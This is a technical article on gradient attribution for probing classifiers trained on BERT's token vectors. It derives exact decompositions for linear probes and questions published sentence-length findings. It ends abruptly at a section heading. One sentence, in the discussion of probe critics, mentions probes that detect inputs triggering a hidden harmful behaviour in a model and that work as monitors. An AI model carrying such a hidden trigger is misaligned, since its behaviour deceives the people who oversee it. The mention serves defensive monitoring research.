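# Gradient attribution for probing classifiers: where the information a probe finds comes from

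## Probes, token vectors and gradient attribution

A probing classifier, also called a probe or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether they contain information about a property of the input, such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical number of a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Probing has since become routine, and *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, analysed 147 studies that use probes.

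A probe's accuracy is one number for a whole test set. Gradient attribution gives a score for each token in a sentence, computed from the derivative of the probe's output with respect to its input. Researchers can use these scores to see which parts of the sentence contributed to the probe's answer.

### From a sentence to token vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT, a Google model that dominated probing research around 2020, adds a special token at each end of the sentence. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, adds a vector for the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token, called its token vector, token representation or hidden state at that layer. The base version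 of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 layers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 120 token vectors, not counting the starting ones.

Information passes between tokens only in a layer's attention step. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. It takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax function turns these products into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. The result for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values $v_j$, $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. BERT-base does this twelve times in parallel in every layer, with separate learned matrices, and combines the results. The layer then adds the combined result to the token's old vector, rescales the sum, and runs it through a feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

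As a result, each token vector comes to hold information from other tokens. This is called token mixing, or context mixing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). In BERT, the mixing runs in both directions along the sentence. In GPT-type models, a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

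*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared the size of what a token vector receives from other tokens in a single attention step with the size of what it keeps from itself. An even split would give a mixing ratio of 0.5, and the measured ratio was considerably lower, so most of the vector still comes from itself after one step. But the mixing accumulates over layers, and by the upper layers the vector at the position of "horse" may hold much about the rest of the sentence. A property that a researcher finds in that vector may therefore not have come from the word "horse".

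### Training a probe

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presented ten probing tasks that became a standard benchmark as part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors. Two tasks cover surface facts: how long the sentence is, and which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three cover syntax: whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, how deep the parse tree is, and which constituents are at the top of the tree. The benchmark groups the other five as semantic: the tense of the main verb, whether the main clause's subject is singular or plural, whether its direct object is singular or plural, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one, and whether two coordinate clauses have been swapped.

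The sentences come from a corpus of books and are 5 to 28 words long. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with equal numbers in every class. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels. For object number, the target nouns in the test set are never targets in training, so a probe can't rely on memorising that "horses" is plural.

To build the probe, a researcher runs every sentence through the network and stores the token vectors of one layer. The network's weights stay frozen because training them might change the vectors to suit the probing task, and the result would then no longer describe the original model.

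Sentences differ in length, and the probe needs an input of fixed size. Mean pooling solves this by averaging the token vectors:

$$h_{avg} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, averaged BERT's token vectors, leaving out padding and the special opening token. The usual alternative was to use that opening token's vector as a summary of the sentence. For object number, averaging did better than this in every layer, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

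The simplest probe multiplies the averaged vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into probabilities for "singular" and "plural". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the labelled sentences. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT. The probes' accuracy on object number was 82% at the first layer, 86% at layers 5 to 7, and 83% at the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

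Those figures are less impressive beside the benchmark's own baselines. Conneau and colleagues also averaged static word vectors, which involve no token mixing because a word has the same vector in every sentence. A probe on these averages reached 79.8%. They attribute this to redundancy, since in 78.7% of the test sentences the object's number is also the majority number in the whole sentence. Label errors set a rough ceiling, as the parser's label was correct in only 86.5% of 200 sentences checked. The encoders that clearly exceeded this figure had learned from the same parser's output and probably imitated its mistakes. BERT's layers therefore fall within a range of about seven points, between the word-vector baseline and this ceiling.

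### Sensitivity and contribution

Researchers first used gradient attribution on image classifiers, where the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel shows which regions matter. In text, each token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, so the method must also reduce hundreds of derivatives to one score per token.

One option is to average the absolute values of the gradient's entries, or to take the length of the gradient vector. This plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how far the output would move if the token vector changed a little. It has no sign, so it cannot separate a token that supports the label from one that counts against it. It also leaves out what the token vector contains. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* raises this objection to using gradients to measure how token vectors influence each other.

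The other option multiplies the gradient by the vector itself. For a probe on mean-pooled vectors, Mohebbi and colleagues computed

$$s_i = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{avg}} \cdot h_i$$

where $y_c$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label and $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$. The dot product yields one signed number per token, the gradient-times-activation score. A positive score means that the token vector pushes the probe towards the label, a negative score that it pushes away.

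Suppose vectors have two numbers and the gradient for "singular" is (2, −1). A token with the vector (3, 1) scores 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, so it supports "singular". A token with the vector (1, 4) scores 2·1 − 1·4 = −2, so it opposes "singular". The plain gradient would give both tokens the same value, 1.5, because mean pooling weights every token equally.

Attention weights have a poor record of showing which tokens matter, though they may seem a more direct guide because the model already computes them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* hid a word in sentences where a single other word determines its correct form, then tested how well various scores identified that other word. Raw attention weights did worse at this than random numbers.

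### What accuracy leaves open

High accuracy shows that a property is encoded, in the sense that a classifier can recover it from the representation. It leaves open which tokens carry the property, whether the representation or the probe supplies the result, and whether the model uses the property for its own output. These are separate matters, and an invented sentence shows how they come apart:

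> The farmers sold a horse that was lame.

Suppose that a probe on BERT's averaged vectors correctly labels the object as singular. The information could have come from the vector at "horse", the obvious candidate, but also from those at "a" and "was", which are singular too, or even from the one at the full stop, if token mixing carried it that far. If gradient attribution gives the highest score to "a", then the probe uses the vector at "a", meaning that changing this vector changes the probe's output.

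The probe may still contribute much to the correct answer. In the sentence, "farmers" is plural, while "a", "horse" and "was" are singular. A probe that had learned only to count singular and plural words would answer "singular" by three to one, even if no vector recorded which noun is the object. The same probe would fail on "The farmer was selling horses", where the count is two to one for the singular but the object is plural. With such a probe, the number of each word comes from the representation, but the guess that the object matches the majority comes from the probe. The redundancy in the benchmark makes this a practical concern, and so does another result from Conneau and colleagues, in which a recurrent network with random, untrained weights and ready-made word vectors scored 81.9% on object number, about the same as BERT's first layer. Researchers try to measure the probe's contribution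 with control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels.

A probe's accuracy would be the same whether or not BERT itself uses the information. BERT is trained largely to fill in hidden words. When "was" is hidden, the choice between "was" and "were" depends on the grammatical number of "horse". If a researcher erases the information about number from the vector at "a" and BERT still prefers "was", then the vector that mattered most to the probe was not necessary for BERT's choice. BERT may take the number from "horse", or hold it in several places at once. A property counts as used by the model only if removing or changing it in the representation alters the model's output. Testing this requires an experiment on the model.

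Belinkov traces the problem to the design of probing, in which the model and the probe are trained separately and the model's original task plays no part once the vectors are stored. Results from newer models are consistent with this. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the results of syntactic probes on 32 open-weight language models of up to 8 billion parameters with a behavioural test of whether each model gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The probe results did not explain how well the models did on the test.

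### Layer-by-layer probing and its critics

Up to 2021, most probing of transformers went layer by layer, mainly to map where each kind of information is easiest to read. The best-known map is in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which reports results from probes trained on a frozen BERT for eight labelling tasks. One measure was the weight the probe learned to give each layer, and the other was how much the score rose as the probe gained access to each additional layer. Both placed parts of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly all of them.

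The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes with access to only the lower layers labelled Toronto a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, after the probes had labelled Toronto as the thing that got smoked. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but information about parts of speech was more spread out than the peak at one layer suggests. Tenney and colleagues cautioned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it, and that a probe can miss a pattern that is there.

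Layer-wise accuracy also doesn't show why some layers do better than others. Sentence-length accuracy might fall from layer to layer because every token vector loses the information, or because all but a few do, and the accuracy curve would look the same in both cases. Mohebbi and colleagues set out to fill this gap in 2021 by scoring tokens within each layer. To their knowledge, nobody had applied attribution methods to layer-wise probing before. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes their work as a response to layer-wise studies that could not explain why certain layers specialise.

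Reviewers have become more precise about what probes can show. One of Belinkov's complaints in 2021 was that nobody could tell whether a score of, say, 87.8 was high or low without a baseline and an upper bound. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as a way to establish that information is present, compare layers and generate hypotheses, but not as evidence that a model uses the information. They cite simple linear probes that separated, almost without error, the inputs that trigger a hidden harmful behaviour in a model from those that do not. Knowing that information is present is sometimes enough, and a probe like this can work as a monitor even if the user does not understand the mechanism.

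Barez and colleagues also criticize attribution, because gradient-based maps can highlight inputs to which a model is insensitive, and different methods can disagree about the same input. They think a probe needs a causal test even when a gradient analysis accompanies it. These problems are less serious for the narrower task of explaining a probe's own output, because a probe is small enough that one can work out exactly what its gradient score computes.

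## What a gradient score for a probe computes

Mohebbi and colleagues borrowed the gradient-times-activation score from work on explaining whole networks. If a probe is linear, the score divides the probe's output exactly among the tokens.

### From sensitivity to a signed score

Near any given input, a linear function approximates a network's output well, even if the network as a whole is far from linear. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied this idea to text. For the score $S_c$ that a network gives to class $c$, and the vector $e$ of an input word, they wrote

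$$S_c(e) \approx w(e)^\top e + b, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

They then kept only the slope $w(e)$ and called the absolute values of its entries saliency. Their average is the plain gradient score.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how gradient saliency can mislead. A simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network classified it as positive with high confidence. It must therefore have relied on the first clause for the full sentence, even though the words in that clause had low saliency. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough a guide to highly nonlinear models.

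Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, measured how much each position in a hidden layer of a convolutional network contributed to the network's decision about a movie review or a news item. They took the dot product of the gradient and the activation vector at each position. This restores the term $w(e)^\top e$, which the earlier method dropped after computing its slope. They argued that the gradient alone measures only sensitivity, and that it is fixed once training ends, so the score depends on the sentence only because of the multiplication. The gradient isn't fixed in their own network, where ReLU units and max pooling produce different gradients for different sentences, but it is fixed for the output of a linear probe before that output is converted into a probability.

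*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what the multiplication changes. Suppose your capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts you put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if you have put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that the first contributes \$105,000 and the second only \$10,000. Asking which tokens a probe's answer came from is likewise a question about contributions.

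### One gradient for all tokens

In the convolutional network, each position had its own gradient. A probe on mean-pooled vectors is different, because its output $y_c$ depends on a token vector $h_i$ only through the average of all $n$ token vectors. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{avg}}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every token in the sentence, which is why the plain gradient can't rank them. The signed score can, because it also contains $h_i$. With $g$ for the gradient with respect to the average,

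$$s_i = g \cdot h_i = \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert h_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the token vector and $g$. The score thus ranks the tokens of a sentence by their projection on a single direction. A token can rank high because its vector points along that direction, or because the vector is long and points there only loosely.

For a linear probe, the direction is also the same in every sentence. Such a probe computes a raw score, the logit $z = w \cdot h_{avg} + b$, from learned weights $w$ and a bias $b$. With two classes, the logistic function turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose gradient is

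$$g = p(1-p)\,w$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is always positive, so $g$ points along $w$ (or along $-w$ for the other class). With more than two classes, each class $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and probability $p_k$, and the gradient becomes $p_c\,(w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k)$. Its direction changes from sentence to sentence with the probabilities. This does not happen in the tasks that Mohebbi and colleagues analysed. Four of them have two classes, and for sentence length they trained the probe to output a number, so the gradient of a linear probe is $w$.

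A linear probe's ranking of tokens therefore depends entirely on the direction of $w$ learned in training. This direction may differ from the one in which the network encodes the property, because a classifier can also give weight to a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the target but cancels noise in another variable.

### An exact decomposition for linear probes

Writing out the average in the logit gives

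$$z = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot h_i + b$$

The average projection therefore equals the logit minus the bias. Applying the weights to each token vector, averaging the results and adding the bias gives the same logit as applying the probe to the pooled vector. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) proves the same identity for image classifiers that average over locations before a final linear layer. This identity is the basis of class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a label.

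For a linear probe's logit, the five attribution methods that Ancona and colleagues compared are interchangeable. The methods include gradient times input and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that all five give identical results if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They also proved that this is the only case in which, for all five methods, the attributions of any set of features add up to the change in output from setting the whole set to zero. In general, attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

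One choice remains even for a linear probe. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, stated or not, against which it measures contributions. For the gradient-times-activation score, the reference is the zero vector. If a researcher replaces $h_i$ with zeros and still divides by $n$, the logit falls by exactly $w \cdot h_i / n$. Leaving the token out and averaging the other $n-1$ vectors lowers the logit by a different amount:

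$$z - z_{-i} = \frac{w \cdot (h_i - h_{avg})}{n-1}$$

Leaving a token out compares its projection with the sentence's average instead of with zero. The tokens keep the same order, but the signs of their scores may change. For example, if a token's projection is 0.5 and the sentence's average is 1, its gradient score is positive, yet leaving it out raises the logit. A positive gradient score therefore means that the token raises the logit relative to a zero vector, which is no more natural a reference than the average token.

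### A worked example

Take a two-class linear probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias 0, and a sentence of three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The averaged vector is (1, 1), and the logit is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. The probability of the first class is 0.73, and the slope $p(1-p)$ is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197 before rounding. If the first class is the correct one, the scores are:

| Token vector | Projection on $w$ | Score (slope × projection) | Score divided by $n = 3$ |
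|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The projections average 1, which equals the logit because the bias is zero. The first and third tokens have the same projection even though their vectors differ a lot. The first vector is short and points nearly along $w$, while the third is almost three times as long but at a much wider angle to $w$.

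Differentiating the logit instead of the probability would give the projections themselves as scores. Ferrando and colleagues note that both choices are common. Mohebbi and colleagues use $y_c$ for the logit when they describe the earlier method and for the probability in their own formula. For a two-class probe, the choice doesn't change the order or signs of the scores within a sentence, but it affects comparisons between sentences because the slope shrinks as the probe becomes more confident.

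### The missing factor of 1/n

The last column of the table contains the scores computed from the true derivative with respect to each token vector. The published formula and the version in *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, a blog post about the work, both differentiate with respect to the average and so omit the factor $1/n$.

Research on image classifiers has long dealt with the same constant. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which generalised class activation maps to other convolutional networks, derives the constant and notes that normalising the map for display removes it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) finds the same for its own variant, and describes the constant as the result of spreading each weight equally over all the averaged locations. Dropping the constant is harmless in an image model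 that has the same number of locations for every image.

The factor makes no difference to a ranking within one sentence, or to scores normalised within it. But sentences vary in length, so the factor matters if someone averages raw scores over a test set, or compares a token in a short sentence with one in a long sentence. If two tokens each have a projection of 2, one in a sentence of 5 tokens and the other in a sentence of 28, the first adds 0.4 to its sentence's logit and the second about 0.07. The published formula gives them the same score when the slopes are equal. Omitting the factor is a particular problem when the probe predicts sentence length, because $n$ is then nearly the same as what the probe has to predict.

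The factor also matters for any claim about shares of the output. In the example, the projections add up to 3, which is three times the logit they are meant to explain.

### Correct class or predicted class

Mohebbi and colleagues differentiate the probability of the correct class, even when the probe predicts a different one, because they want to explain the representations rather than evaluate the classifier. Ancona and colleagues describe the correct class as the usual target in classification, but Yuan and colleagues use the class the model predicted.

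In a two-class task the probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are opposites. Scoring the correct class instead of the predicted class therefore changes the result only when the probe is wrong, and then it reverses every sign. If the correct label in the worked example is the second class, the probe is wrong, because it gives the first class a probability of 0.73. The scores for the correct class are −0.39, 0.20 and −0.39. The middle token ranks highest because it was the only one with a negative score for the predicted class, and the two tokens responsible for the mistake rank lowest.

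The object-number probes were wrong on 14 to 18% of test sentences, depending on the layer, which is often enough for this to matter. An average over the whole test set mixes sentences where a high score marks the evidence behind the probe's answer with sentences where it marks evidence that was outweighed. Researchers could report scores separately for sentences the probe classified correctly and incorrectly. To explain an error, they would need the scores for the predicted class.

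Taking absolute values removes the problem in two-class tasks, but it also hides whether a token vector supports or opposes a class. For sentence length, where there is no class to choose, Mohebbi and colleagues plotted absolute, normalised scores. Signed scores would have shown whether each token vector raised or lowered the estimate.

### Hidden layers and integrated gradients

Some probes have a hidden layer, which applies a nonlinear function between two sets of weights. All tokens in a sentence still have the same gradient, because the probe's only input is their average. But the gradient now depends on that average, so its direction can differ between sentences, and the average projection generally no longer equals the logit minus a fixed bias. The score is then a local approximation of how the probe responds to small changes around this sentence's average, and it may not correctly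 predict the effect of removing a token vector.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example in which the gradient misses an input's effect. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 increased the output by 1. If a probe's output flattened like this, every token in the sentence would score zero.

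Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the small example with a baseline of 0, the path passes through the region where $f$ is still rising, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

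For a probe $f$ on mean-pooled vectors and a baseline of zero, the formula simplifies. Scaling every token vector by $\alpha$ also scales their average by $\alpha$, so the contribution of token $i$ is

$$IG_i = \frac{1}{n}\, h_i \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla f(\alpha\, h_{avg})\, d\alpha$$

The integral is again the same for every token. So even with a hidden layer, integrated gradients rank the tokens of a sentence by their projection on one direction, which may differ from the direction of the ordinary gradient. With a linear probe, the two directions are the same and only the common factor differs. In the worked example, the integrated gradients are 0.15, −0.08 and 0.15, which add up to 0.23, the rise in probability from 0.50 at the zero vector to 0.73. The gradient scores, with the factor $1/n$, add up to only 0.20 because they use the slope at the end of the path, where the logistic curve has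 begun to flatten.

Integrated gradients offer little advantage for ranking tokens with a linear probe. For a probe with a hidden layer, they have the advantage of accounting for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient computations, which take very little time for a function as small as a probe. Integrated gradients also require a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a zero vector and advise checking that the output there is close to zero, or at least neutral. A probe's output at the zero vector depends on its biases, and the path from the baseline to the input passes through scaled-down averages that probably resemble no sentence in the training data.

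It isn't clear which case applies to the BERT results, because Mohebbi and colleagues call their classifier simple but do not state its architecture. They took their training settings from *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (2019), in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah searched the range of settings recommended for SentEval for the best classifier. Knowing the source of the settings does not establish whether the probe had a hidden layer.

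A hidden layer might not change much in practice. Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network that classified film reviews by sentiment. They set random groups of features to zero and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of each group's attributions. The two correlated almost perfectly for nearly all group sizes, and all five attribution methods gave equivalent results, so the network behaved almost like a linear model. A small probe may well behave the same way, and a researcher can check this with the same test, which takes little compute.

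### Where the gradient stops

Li and colleagues followed the gradient through the entire network, back to the vectors of the input words. Mohebbi and colleagues follow it only through the probe and the averaging step, stopping at the token vectors of the probed layer without going through the BERT layers that produced them. Ferrando and colleagues' list of weaknesses of gradient attribution includes saturation, where the gradient vanishes because the output has flattened, and shattering, where gradients in deep networks come to resemble noise. Neither affects a linear probe, because its logit does not flatten and it has only one layer.

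The drawback is that the score applies to the vector at a position, not the word there. If the full stop in "The farmers sold a horse that was lame." had the highest score for "singular", that score would be the same whether token mixing had brought the information there from "horse", "a" or "was". Telling these cases apart requires following the gradient back through BERT itself.

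## Sentence length and position in BERT

Sentence length is the simplest property that Mohebbi and colleagues probed. They concluded that most information about word position is lost on the way up through BERT's layers, but that the tokens at the end of a sentence keep some of it. However, an average of token vectors can reveal a sentence's length even if no vector stores a position, and the gradient scores could look much the same whether or not the vectors store positions.

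### The design of the study

Mohebbi and colleagues analysed the version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters on five of SentEval's ten tasks: sentence length, swapped neighbouring words, tense, object number and swapped clauses. They left out subject number because many of its labels were wrong, often because a name ending in "s", such as Zeus or Lois, was labelled plural.

They trained each layer's probe three times per task and ran the analysis on the test sentences. The averaged vector leaves out the opening token but includes the separator, the special token that BERT adds at the end of a sentence. They also ran the evaluation on RoBERTa, a model with nearly the same architecture, and found very similar patterns, but published only the BERT results.

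Compared with a probe that reads only the first token, averaging helped most on sentence length, where it raised accuracy by up to 31 percentage points. The gains reached 19 points on swapped words and 5 on tense. On swapped clauses, averaging raised accuracy slightly in the lower layers but lowered it by up to 4 points in the upper ones.

### Length accuracy from layer to layer

SentEval sorts sentences into ranges of length, but Mohebbi and colleagues rounded their probe's numerical output and counted it as correct only if it matched the sentence's exact length in words. The probe therefore also had to allow for words that BERT splits into several tokens. The table shows the results for selected layers, and its last column subtracts the published gain from averaging.

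| Layer | Accuracy, averaged vectors | Accuracy, opening token only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The fall in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.44 probably overstates the loss of information, because an estimate that is off by one word counts as completely wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.3 words at an accuracy of 0.91 and about 0.9 words at 0.44. On that assumption, the probe on the last layer is still typically within a word of the right answer for sentences of 5 to 28 words.

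Mohebbi and colleagues ranked frequent tokens by the absolute value of their gradient-times-activation scores to find out which ones the probes used. The separator and the full stop ranked highest in the higher layers. The scores are normalised, so a token's larger share in a higher layer does not mean that it holds more information there than in a lower one.

Mohebbi and colleagues then plotted the vectors of four frequent tokens from many sentences, coloured by the token's position, using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that similar ones are close together. In the final layers, the vectors of the separator and the full stop still formed a pattern by position, but those of "the" and "and" did not. From the scores and the plots, they inferred that sentence-ending tokens carry position information up through the layers, though both the paper and *Delving into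 BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* call these tokens only "partially responsible".

### Position fades in ordinary tokens

Mohebbi and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to the fading of the position vectors that BERT adds at the input. For this fading, they cite *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019). Voita and her co-authors trained their own six-layer transformers, one of them on BERT's task of filling in hidden words. They collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and, for each occurrence, found the five other occurrences of the same word with the most similar vectors. In low layers, these came from similar positions in their sentences. In higher layers, the positions were further apart, and more so for the models that predict words than for one trained to translate.

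Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) tested BERT itself more directly in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. They trained a linear probe to predict a token's position from its own vector, with no averaging. The probe was almost perfect in the lowest three layers, then gradually got worse. RoBERTa's higher layers retained more positional information than BERT's.

Their result fits the length curve well. If every token vector has a component proportional to its position, averaging the vectors gives a component proportional to $(n+1)/2$, the mean of the positions from 1 to $n$. A linear probe can recover the length exactly from this. Length accuracy is at least 0.89 in the three layers where position is almost perfectly readable.

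Neither study reports separate results for separators and full stops, so neither tests whether these tokens are an exception. The evidence for an exception comes only from the gradient scores and the plots.

### How an average reveals length

The scores have another possible explanation, which Mohebbi and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the separator's vector is identical in every sentence, contains no information about position, and has the value 1 in a dimension where all other tokens have 0. The average of $n$ token vectors then has the value $1/n$ in that dimension, which is 0.2 for a sentence of five tokens and 0.05 for a sentence of twenty. A probe can determine the length from this value, even though the separator's vector only identifies the token as a separator.

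The same applies to any token that occurs once per sentence, as the final full stop does in most sentences. It does not apply in the same way to "the" and "and", because longer sentences tend to contain more of them. This explanation therefore predicts high scores for the two tokens that scored highest. Gradient scores can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because the probe's output depends heavily on the separator's vector in both.

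In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) use the same arithmetic in a proof about GPT-type models without position vectors. They construct an attention head that gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. The first token has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so at position $t$ the head outputs $1/t$, which the feed-forward network can convert into $t$. In an encoder such as BERT, where every token attends to the whole sentence, such a head would output $1/n$ everywhere. Each token vector would then contain the sentence's length but not the token's own position, so a probe that finds length would not necessarily find position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) likewise argues that encoders should be unable to learn absolute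 positions without position vectors.

Averages of word vectors can also reveal sentence length without any marked token. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged static word vectors, which don't encode word position. A classifier sorted the averages into eight ranges of sentence length with 45 to 65% accuracy, depending on the size of the vectors. Always guessing the most common range would give 20%. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier was not just recognising words typical of long sentences. They found that the norm of the average vector decreases as sentences get longer. If the values in each dimension are spread around zero, they increasingly cancel out as more words are averaged.

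This second effect is probably weaker in BERT. Luo and colleagues found that BERT's token vectors point in similar directions, especially in the higher layers, so they cancel out less than static word vectors do. A linear probe could not make much use of the effect anyway, because it uses a projection of the vector rather than the vector's length.

### How much the marker could explain

Whether a constant separator could account for an accuracy of 0.44 depends on the type of probe. Let the separator's projection on the probe's weights be $m$, and let every other token have the projection $c$. A linear probe then outputs

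$$\frac{m + (n-1)c}{n} + b = \frac{m-c}{n} + c + b$$

This is a straight-line function of $1/n$, but the probe has to predict $n$. In the simplest case, the target is $n$ itself and all values from 5 to 28 are equally common. The best-fitting line then has a typical error of about 3 words. After rounding, it is correct for only three of the 24 lengths (7, 20 and 21), an accuracy of 0.125. Adding more constant tokens, such as a final full stop, doesn't help, because their contributions are also proportional to $1/n$.

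If the probes were linear, a constant separator could therefore explain only part of the result, and some token vectors in the last layer must vary with length or position. But Mohebbi and colleagues may have used probes with a hidden layer, which can learn to turn $1/n$ into $n$. In that case, a constant separator could explain the whole result.

The formula also raises a problem for the view that the separator stores its position. If the separator's projection is proportional to its position, $kn$, then averaging divides this by $n$ and leaves $k$, which is the same in every sentence. The separator's vector contains the position, but this doesn't help a linear probe on the average. To help, the projection would have to change with position in some other way, for instance in proportion to $n^2$. This is possible because BERT learns its position vectors, which need not lie on a straight line.

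### What the plots add

The plots are the best evidence that the separator's vector in the high layers varies with the separator's position. They show the token vectors directly, without averaging or a probe, and identical vectors could not form a pattern by position.

The plots don't show how large this variation is, because t-SNE preserves which vectors are close to each other but not the size of the differences. The vector of "the" also varies with the noun that follows and much else in the sentence. If the separator's vector varies less for other reasons, even a small effect of position could determine how its vectors are arranged in the plot, while an equally large effect on "the" would be hidden by other differences. Luo and colleagues' probe shows how a classifier can detect position even when it isn't obvious, by using one direction and ignoring the rest.

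The comparison is also uneven because the separator always comes last. Its position is the sentence's length in tokens, so colouring its vectors by position is the same as colouring them by length. The position of "the" is a much weaker indicator of sentence length. The separator might have kept its own position vector, or it might have received information about length through attention, as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction. Colouring the vectors of "the" by sentence length would make the comparison fairer.

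Other research has found that separators and punctuation have unusual values in BERT's high layers. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and recorded values more than six standard deviations from the mean in the output of the feed-forward networks of layers 10 and 11. Over 97% of these extreme values occurred at separators, full stops and commas, and only in a few dimensions. A marker with a large value in a fixed dimension would make $1/n$ easy to read from an average. But they measured the values before the layer's final rescaling and did not report whether they are constant across sentences.

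Bondarenko and colleagues explain these values by noting that attention weights must add up to one, so a head that should leave a token unchanged still has to put its weight somewhere. Heads in BERT put it on separators and punctuation, whose value vectors are small and add almost nothing. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had already suggested this, based on the finding that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, while changes in this attention hardly affect BERT's output. It also discusses whether the separator collects information about the whole sentence for other heads to read, but describes this as less likely. If the separator mainly receives unused attention, BERT may make little use of any length information in its vector, even though a probe can read it.

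### Controls that would decide

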